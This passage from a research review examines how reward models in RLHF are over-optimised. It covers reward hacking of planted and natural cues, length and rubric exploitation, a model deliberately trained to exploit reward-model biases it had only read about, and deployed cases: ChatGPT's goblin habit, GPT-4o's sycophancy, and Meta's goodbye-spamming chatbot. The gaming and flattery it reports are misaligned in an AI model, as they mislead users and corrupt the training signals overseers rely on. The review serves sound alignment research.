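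A sign constraint removes the direct reward for a behaviour, but correlated items may take over part of it. In the earlier example of a cue that raters also like, the fitted weights are 0.33 for quality and 0.13 for the cue. If a constraint stops the cue's weight from going above zero, the best weight for quality rises to 0.40. This increase is harmless if the quality item really measures quality, but if it measures warmth, the reward may still favour many of the same sycophantic answers.

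Limiting the items in a rubric can also block a bias, even without sign constraints. Gaebler and colleagues had chatbots recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose name and pronouns indicated their gender. They corrupted the preference labels to favour stereotypical recommendations, then trained ordinary neural reward models and rubric-based ones on these labels. As the corruption increased, chatbots trained with the neural reward models made substantially more stereotypical recommendations, and the effect carried over to film recommendations. Chatbots trained with rubric-based rewards changed little, with or without sign constraints. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender but none for which gender benefits, so the reward could not directly represent the stereotype.

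The reward also can't directly credit any good quality missing from the list. Gaebler and colleagues warn that a behaviour outside the list can't be controlled directly and may become a proxy that training exploits. Their experiments tested this only mildly, because the chatbots learned from a fixed set of candidate answers and could not search for new ones that scored higher.

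## Evidence from training runs: do surface features cause over-optimisation?

Testing whether a surface feature causes over-optimisation requires a training run, and ideally two. Researchers would build two reward models that are identical except that only one rewards the feature, train the same starting policy against each, and have a judge that doesn't share the reward models' biases rate the answers. They would then compare the two policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. If quality falls only with the model that rewards the feature, the feature caused the fall.

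Training runs have to be compared at the same KL divergence because editing a reward model often also changes the spread of its scores. Halving every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$, so a reward model with a smaller spread moves the policy less. That alone could prevent a decline in quality, even if the reward model still rewarded the surface feature.

Gans's invented example with three possible answers shows what a positive result would look like. The reward is 0.6 times an answer's quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. At $\beta = 0.02$, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.70 and an average quality of 0.85. Without the spurious term, the policy at the same divergence has an average quality of 0.90, and further optimisation never lowers it. The spurious term therefore lowers average quality by 0.05 at that divergence and causes all of the later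 decline.

None of the studies below meets every part of this test, though some come fairly close.

### Early experiments with planted and natural cues

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained small text generators on tasks that included Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The generator received the first 36 to 80 cells of a grid and wrote the rest. The reward model learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. The researchers planted 500 invalid grids in the half labelled valid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7.

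These 500 grids were 0.05% of the data, and the reward model classified 99.3% of held-out grids correctly. But it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tested. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid solved 74.7% of puzzles. After reinforcement learning, its average reward was above 0.8, but about 85% of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid.

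The measure of quality is perfect here, and the final 7 is so specific that the planted cue was almost certainly involved. But there was no second run with clean labels. That comparison matters because training can collapse just as badly when the labels contain no spurious correlation, as another version of the puzzle shows. In that version, every grid in the reward model's training data ended in 1, so the last digit predicted nothing. The reward model wrongly accepted only 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 ending in other digits, which it had never seen. The generator again earned a reward above 0.8, with fewer than 10% of its grids valid.

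Pang and colleagues found a naturally occurring cue in Chinese-to-English translation. They trained a reward model to score each word, using translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses unmarked. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to over three quarters. The generator trained by imitation scored 23.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, but scores never exceeded 21.0 after reinforcement learning.

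In other runs, one generator kept inserting the word "conduct", producing sentences in which countries "have been able to conduct the evidence", and another overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that if one such token were suppressed, the generator would just overuse another. If so, even the two-reward-model test could mislead. Removing the ellipsis might leave quality just as low because "conduct" would replace it, even though spurious cues as a group caused the decline.

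### The over-optimisation curve and the part played by length

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgement is too expensive to collect at every step of many runs, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled preference pairs with the gold model, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

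The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which requires choosing among roughly 1,400 samples. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. A stronger KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, so it acted mainly like early stopping.

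These curves meet two parts of the test, since they show quality at every KL divergence and measure it separately from the proxy. But the proxies differed in size and data, and no comparison isolated a single feature. The gold model is also a reward model, so if it scores long answers higher, padding raises the gold score and doesn't show up as over-optimisation.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that much of the rise in reward during RLHF across three preference datasets came from longer answers. They then ran RLHF with a reward based on length alone, which reproduced most of the improvement from the full reward models.

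A language model judged that improvement, and such judges often give long answers higher scores. The extra length may have added useful detail that the starting policy had left out, or the judge may have shared the reward model's bias. Either way, rewarding length alone could produce much of RLHF's apparent gain in these settings. That is a serious criticism of the reward models, but it isn't a case of over-optimisation, because measured quality went up. The researchers also tried several ways of achieving the same gains without the extra length, with mixed success.

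### A reward model that liked apologies

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies and received inflated rewards, and this time the training run collapsed.

This is a single case, presented in an appendix as an illustration. No second run used a reward model whose scores were unaffected by apologies, so other errors in the reward model may have contributed. The run did at least follow the sequence that the theory predicts, in which a cue earns extra reward, appears in more responses, and eventually crowds out useful content.

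Huang and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to a broader cause than surface features. In their account, the reward model's errors grow because it stays fixed while the policy's answers drift away from the ones it was trained on. They therefore keep updating the reward model during training. Their method feeds the policy's internal activations into the scoring layer and retrains that layer after each step on pairs made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

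The remedy raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy from 30.2% to 38.2%, and its length-adjusted win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. Answers became slightly shorter, and the policy moved further from its starting point than it did without the remedy. Replacing the activations with random noise gave a win rate of only 26.4%, so the activations carry useful information.

This is good evidence that a policy can move a long way without getting worse, provided the reward model is good enough. It is weaker evidence about surface cues, because the updated reward model was also more accurate in general, predicting 78.6% of held-out preferences instead of 72.3%, and that alone could explain the better policy. The new training pairs also take their labels from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model already favoured apologies, the apologetic answer would often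 be labelled the better one, and it is not obvious how such labels would correct that bias.

### Penalising length

The experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* comes closest to the test. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a leading Skywork reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points of reward for every 100 tokens in the answer. They did four runs at each of three values of $\lambda$ (0, 4 and 8) and changed only this length penalty between settings.

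| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Neither multiple-choice accuracy nor sycophancy changed to a statistically significant degree. The penalty caused the damage, since training without it left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels.

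This is close to the opposite of what one would expect if a bias toward length were driving over-optimisation. The policy trained on the unaltered reward showed no decline on these measures, but the policy trained with the penalty meant to correct length bias did. However, the penalty may have done more than cancel a bias, because its size was fixed in advance, regardless of how much the reward model favoured length. Fein and colleagues had found that several recent reward models, including Skywork's, already gave padded mathematical solutions lower scores. If this reward model had little bias toward length to begin with, the penalty added a reward for brevity.

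The paper calls the effect reward bias substitution and attributes it to optimisation shifting from length to confidence. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. A small calculation shows that this shift can happen even if the reward for confidence stays the same.

Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed over the reference model's answers to a prompt, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of $\rho$. If the reward gives them weights $g_L$ and $g_C$, the optimal policy shifts their averages by

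$$\Delta_L = \frac{g_L + \rho\, g_C}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_C = \frac{g_C + \rho\, g_L}{\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$, $g_L = 0.4$, $g_C = 0.3$ and $\rho = -0.5$, where $\rho$ is negative because longer answers hedge more. Confidence then rises by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If developers remove the reward for length, confidence rises by 0.3, three times as much, because the reward for length no longer offsets part of the reward for confidence.

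Removing the length term lowers the KL divergence in this example, $(g_L^2 + 2\rho\, g_L g_C + g_C^2)/2\beta^2$, from 0.065 to 0.045, so comparing the two policies at the same $\beta$ understates the effect. At equal divergence, confidence would rise by 0.36. *Reward Bias Substitution* compared its runs at a fixed $\beta$ and a fixed number of steps, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference between them comes from unequal amounts of optimisation.

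It also leaves open whether overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. A policy trained to be brief may skip the working that leads to a right answer, and the extra confidence would then be only a side effect. Penalising both length and confidence would help to settle this. If accuracy then recovered, overconfidence was probably the cause.

The paper then re-examines published corrections for length, using best-of-$N$ selection with five reward models. One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a whole set of answers and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval this reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts all four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length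 preference in either direction. On school mathematics, all five corrected models favoured longer answers. Quality, measured by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, fell for two reward models and rose for two, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points for one.

Removing a length bias can worsen answers to prompts that need long ones. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu et al., 2025) documents this problem and proposes a correction that adapts to the request. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 works, and in five of them, including Bu et al., the correction made answers worse in at least one setting. In two of the five, the decline appeared only when *Reward Bias Substitution* re-evaluated the method. Another 12 measured the policy's answers and found an improvement, but did not check whether other biases had grown. The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction affected a policy's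 quality.

In the training run with a length penalty, answers became shorter without a reliable increase in sycophancy. An increase might have been expected from the researchers' analysis of 14,375 answers by eight chatbots to people whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the chatbot and the prompt. A correlation between two features makes it possible for one to replace the other, but it's a poor guide to which feature will change.

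### Biases that a policy has only read about

A cue can become more common even if the reward never favoured it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, invented 52 biases and wrote synthetic documents describing them as real quirks of reward models. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained a chatbot on the documents, then trained it to display 47 of the biases and held back the other five.

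The chatbot also displayed the held-out biases. It had apparently learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models are said to score highly, and applied it to cues it had encountered only in the documents.

The experiment did not track a reward score against quality, and the researchers deliberately taught the chatbot to exploit biases, so it wasn't a study of over-optimisation. Still, putting chocolate in a dish where it doesn't belong makes the answer worse. The result also complicates the test with two reward models. If a policy has learned from text that raters like long answers, and has been trained to please them, it may write long answers under both reward models. The comparison would then show no effect of length, even though what the policy learned about raters was lowering quality in both runs.

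### Rubric rewards

Scoring answers against a written rubric should leave less room for surface cues to affect the score, because the judge checks for specific content. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, using the same rubrics and training settings. A panel of three frontier models scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but these scores were used only for evaluation, not for training.

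The researchers wanted to know how much of what the policy newly learned to get credit for was undeserved. For each criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier, and let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With $w_{ik}$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}.$$

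With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The rate also rose under the weak judge for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirm that answers got worse in the run trained with the weak judge. The score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. In the run trained with the strong judge, it was still rising at the end, at 0.316. The decline is over-optimisation by the strict definition, and changing only the source of the reward prevented it. However, the two judges differ in overall accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature. The researchers also did not match the runs by KL divergence.

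The mistakes were mostly not about layout or tone. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why each of 53,447 undeserved credits had occurred, and grouped the descriptions:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts, as when a rubric asks for a dose and the reason for it and the answer gives the dose.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer left unstated.
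- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting any mention of the right topic.

The proportions barely changed during training or between judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. Mentioning a topic without making the required point resembles a surface cue, because a policy can add such a mention to almost any answer. The first two kinds of mistake are better described as careless grading of content.

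Even after training with the strong judge, models marking by the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while models asked to judge overall quality without a rubric preferred the original policy's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' structure is responsible, because the gains were concentrated in criteria about what an answer should include. A policy can satisfy such criteria by adding claims, and the rubrics did little to discourage wrong or irrelevant ones.

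The researchers call the evidence for this explanation correlational. Criteria for what an answer should include were associated with longer answers that made more claims, and those answers got lower overall ratings, but the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance. They could do so with a fairly easy version of the two-reward test, keeping the same judge, adding criteria for accuracy and relevance, and comparing the policies at equal divergence. The continued rise on HealthBench is only weak evidence against the explanation, because HealthBench also grades answers by rubric.

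*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained on different rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone, then refined it by comparing two strong answers and turning the difference between them into new or sharper criteria. The table shows how often the trained policy beat Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
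| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| The same, from more varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

In longer runs on health and finance, the refined rubrics also delayed the decline in quality. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the winners, so that any decline would come from the rubric and not from a mismatch between the writer's and the judge's preferences. However, any bias GPT-4.1 has towards a particular style could also enter the rubric and then raise the win rate. The HealthBench score is more independent because it relies on criteria from medical experts, and it rose from 0.300 to 0.351. The refinement changed many criteria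 at once, so the gain shows that more discriminating rewards help, but not whether removing any particular cue contributed.

### Tracing a trait to parts of the reward

Training two policies for every suspected feature takes a lot of compute. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to directly measure what makes a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures on a trait so that researchers can compare explanations they have so far mostly debated without measurements. Apollo Research is mainly concerned with misaligned behaviour, but the framework could also apply to surface cues, which are traits that answers have to varying degrees.

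Shapira and colleagues' result that a trait spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward gives an idea of what such an accounting can look like in the simplest case. If the reward is a weighted sum of parts $f_k$, the covariance for a trait $T$ splits up in the same way:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[T]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(T, r) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{Cov}(T, f_k).$$

Each term is the pressure that one part of the reward puts on the trait. When the trait is quality, the terms show which part of the reward lowers it. The figures below are from two stages of optimisation in Gans's example.

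| β | Pressure from the quality term | Pressure from the spurious term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.0125 | −0.0069 | +0.0056 |
| 0.01 | +0.0267 | −0.0285 | −0.0018 |

The spurious term pushes quality down from early on, but quality starts to fall only once that push is stronger than the upward push from the quality term. Someone measuring the terms during a run could therefore detect the problem before quality declines.

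Researchers would have to estimate how much of a real reward model's score reflects quality and how much reflects spurious cues, and two cues that usually occur together would be hard to tell apart. The covariances also change as the policy does, so measuring them once at the start can't predict the whole run. These estimates would narrow down which features might cause over-optimisation, but researchers would still need to train against an edited reward to confirm that a particular feature does.

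### Other causes of over-optimisation

Errors in a reward model need not involve any surface cue. The simplest kind is random error that is unrelated to quality. Suppose that the reward is quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed over the reference model's answers with variances $s_q^2$ and $s_e^2$. At a KL divergence of $D$, the optimal policy has raised average quality by

$$s_q^2 \sqrt{\frac{2D}{s_q^2 + s_e^2}}.$$

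If the two variances are equal, the gain is 71% of what a perfect reward would bring, and it never turns into a loss. A cue that is independent of quality in this sense likewise wastes some of the optimisation but does not reduce quality. The falling part of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve therefore needs another explanation, such as rare but extreme errors, or errors that get worse as the policy moves away from its starting point.

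Zhang and colleagues show how strongly the policy's quality depends on where the reward model makes its errors. They assume that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the reward model's scores have the same distribution but put some answers in the wrong order. The KL divergence then depends only on $\beta$, so reward models can be compared at equal divergence. The table applies their formula to a reward model that reverses the order of the better half of answers and to one that reverses the worse half. Each entry is the probability that the policy's answer beats a random answer from the reference model.

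| β | KL divergence | Correct order | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 63% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 52% | 98% |

Both reward models misorder half of the answers, but only the one that confuses good answers with excellent ones produces over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. Their theoretical model assumes that reward depends only on quality, so two equally good answers always score the same. Over-optimisation therefore occurs in this model without any spurious features. In practice, a surface cue could well be why a good answer outscores an excellent one, but a reward model that can't detect fine differences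 in quality would have the same effect.

The strongest rival explanation is probably that training leads to answers unlike any in the reward model's data. Besides the Sudoku experiment, where grids ended in new digits, Pang and colleagues trained a system to summarise several articles at once, with a reward for being faithful to all of them. The shortest summary in the reward model's data was seven tokens long, but after training, over 90% of the system's summaries had at most two tokens. A summary that short is almost never unfaithful, and raters had never had the chance to reject one.

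Repetition in translation followed a similar pattern. The reward was BLEURT, a learned metric whose training data contained hardly any repetitive translations. On long passages, it gave an average score of 42.7 to translations in which over 40% of three-word sequences were repeats, and 42.3 to those with less than 20%. Translations became more repetitive as training went on, even though repetition barely affected the score. A cue can thus become common without noticeably raising the reward itself, if whatever produces it raises the reward in some other way and the reward model hasn't learned to penalise it.

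Surface cues and answers unlike the reward model's training data often cause over-optimisation together. Raters may be right to like an apology in the occasional answer that contains one, and a reward model that learned this would go wrong only when the policy began to apologise everywhere, which its training data did not cover. To separate the two causes, researchers could train two policies with the cue left in the reward and two with it removed. In each pair, one policy would use a frozen reward model and the other would use one retrained on labelled answers from the current policy. Researchers would have to hold the cue's effect on the score fixed during retraining, because the new labels would otherwise correct it too. Unfamiliar answers would be the main problem if retraining stopped the decline in answer quality while the cue was still rewarded, and the cue would be the main problem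 if only removing it stopped the decline.

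## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Companies rarely publish training runs that isolate a single feature. But OpenAI has described two cases in which a reward changed ChatGPT in unintended ways, and Meta has published an experiment on its live chatbot. These accounts include details that laboratory studies mostly leave out, such as how a behavior spread through a product and why the company's own checks missed it.

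### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for the check to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. It has not published the underlying rates, so the 175% rise could be from 4 mentions per 10,000 answers to 11.

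The habit was more noticeable in GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, which OpenAI set through a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses. According to OpenAI's chart, as reported in PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for Quirky and 265% for Friendly, and fell for Efficient and Professional.

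OpenAI suspected that training was adding to the effect of the prompt. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to favour the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That percentage requires at least 21 datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but OpenAI does not report how large the difference in reward was.

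The extra reward behind the Nerdy increase of 3,881%, roughly a 40-fold rise, need not have been large. By the earlier formula for the optimal policy, at $\beta = 0.1$ a rare word becomes 40 times as common if it earns 0.1 × ln 40, or about 0.37, of extra reward, equivalent to winning 59% of comparisons. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI's training settings are not public and the two releases differ in many other ways.

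The audit compared different answers rather than counterfactual pairs, which would differ only in whether they mention a goblin. Answers with goblins were probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. Replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a small bug in your code" and scoring the answer again would separate the effect of the goblin from that of the playful tone, but OpenAI does not mention doing this.

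### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that prompt. The absolute rates could still be far apart. For example, if 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 10,000 others mentioned goblins at first, a tenfold rise would bring them to 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. OpenAI concludes that the habit of using these words spread from the Nerdy training to the chatbot's general behaviour.

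Training on reused answers may have reinforced the chatbot's habit of mentioning goblins. Developers often use supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate answers that a chatbot wrote during reinforcement learning. If the reward made the chatbot mention goblins more often, the next model learns the habit from those answers, even where no reward favours it. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but did not measure how much they contributed.

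Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when a habit like this spreads. They fine-tuned small open-weight models under one system prompt on answers that always included the word "goblin", then measured how often the models used the word under other prompts. A Llama model trained with "You are a helpful assistant" used it in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. When the training prompt was a playful-mentor persona much like Nerdy, the habit mostly stayed with the persona, where it was 61.9 percentage points more common than under the other prompts.

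The kind of transfer OpenAI reports is therefore not automatic, and earlier training seems to affect it. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, the gap after further goblin training under other prompts shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of this drop is expected, because the model had already learned the habit outside those prompts. But goblin training also made sycophancy spread more widely when they taught it afterwards, and the gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. This makes OpenAI's feedback loop more plausible, although the experiment used only imitation, with no reward model.

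### The repair and the frogs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (reprinted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

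A word that a model overuses can still belong in some answers. OpenAI had searched for other overused creatures and found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Removing "frog" from an answer about amphibians would make the answer worse, so the word isn't spurious there. The same is true of "goblin" in an answer about Tolkien. A word list, like the short programs in *UNMASK*, can find passages worth checking, but someone still has to judge whether each passage needs the word. A filter that relied on the list alone would also delete legitimate uses, and OpenAI does not explain how its filter handled them.

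OpenAI thought a single unnecessary mention of a goblin could be charming, and it wanted the Nerdy personality to be playful. "Goblin" is probably best described as a proxy feature for playfulness. Training carried the word into answers where nobody had asked for it.

### What the goblin account leaves open

It is still unclear why the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI has not said whether the Nerdy reward came from a model trained on comparisons or from a language model grading answers against a description. Either could have treated a creature metaphor as a sign of playfulness. The vocabulary may also be older than the reward, in which case the reward only needed to amplify an existing habit. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that by April 2026 some users had been noticing the habit for at least a year. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post published before OpenAI's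 explanation, includes the guess that heavy training on code was responsible, because engineers call baffling bugs "cursed". A reader of the post pointed to an old Unix manual in which a gnome gathers the characters a user types.

Rerunning the same training without the Nerdy reward would provide the most useful missing evidence and come close to the test for causation described earlier. If mentions of goblins stayed rare, the reward was necessary for the rise. If they became common anyway, the recycled training data would be a more likely cause. Comparisons with later models can't isolate the cause, because OpenAI changed the reward, the personality and the data together. OpenAI also published no measurements of answer quality, so the case documents the spread of a cue but not over-optimisation.

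Outsiders had trouble reproducing the goblin habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked five GPT-5 models for a creature beginning with G, ten times each with no system prompt. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the five models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers. The article treats this as evidence against a training artefact and leans towards explaining the habit as a state that coding personas sometimes trigger. OpenAI's account suggests that the tests were poorly suited to finding the habit, since a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. If a habit appears in 5% of answers, ten samples also have about a 60% chance of missing it.

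PC Gamer called the Codex instruction a "band aid" that did not fix the root cause. That is fair for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI did remove the reward from later training. The blogger andreea's criticism in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* is more troubling: OpenAI caught the goblins because the word is easy to search for. A subtler habit, such as slightly too much reassurance, would have no single word to count.

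### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a similar but more harmful habit. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI clearly saw the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

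In its brief initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison found this "relatively thin" but was happier with the longer account that followed on 2 May, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, as raters do in several preference datasets. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together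 weakened the primary reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the existing reward scores sycophantic answers 0.10 below candid ones, and each of two changes raises the sycophantic answers by 0.06. With either change alone, candid answers still lead by 0.04 and training reduces sycophancy. With both, sycophantic answers lead by 0.02 and training increases sycophancy, a problem that testing the changes one at a time would not reveal.

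OpenAI gave this explanation as an early assessment a week after the launch. It did not report training a version of the update without the thumbs reward, so the claim that user feedback contributed rests on the company's judgement.

OpenAI's account of why testing failed is more reliable, because the company was describing its own decisions. Its offline tests looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their doubts against the positive results and launched.

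The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal it had just added to training. A chatbot that had learned to win approval would score well on both the reward and the test. The testers' impressions were closer to an independent measure of quality, but OpenAI overruled them. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results are good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

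*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to find real conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to work out whether ChatGPT was at fault. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, it ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight turns running, until the user told it to stop. The method can therefore find a cue that becomes harmful through repetition, which preference pairs tend to miss. It seems less suited to finding sycophancy, because a flattered user may stay in a good mood.

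### Meta's experiment with Love Reactions

Meta deliberately trained on user approval and published a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of its chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a message by holding a finger on it. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Answers with hearts made up 10% of the examples.

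They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama chatbot. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on the Love reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love Reactions | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
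|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The 28% increase is clearly real (95% confidence interval about 19% to 37%), though it amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The interval for the smaller increase is about 1% to 19%.

The chatbot learned a surface behaviour, saying goodbye. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A pleasant conversation probably led to both the goodbye and the heart, but the reward model could learn only that they went together. The most heavily optimised version said goodbye turn after turn to users who typed gibberish. In another example, an optimised chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both optimised versions also asked about half as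 many follow-up questions.

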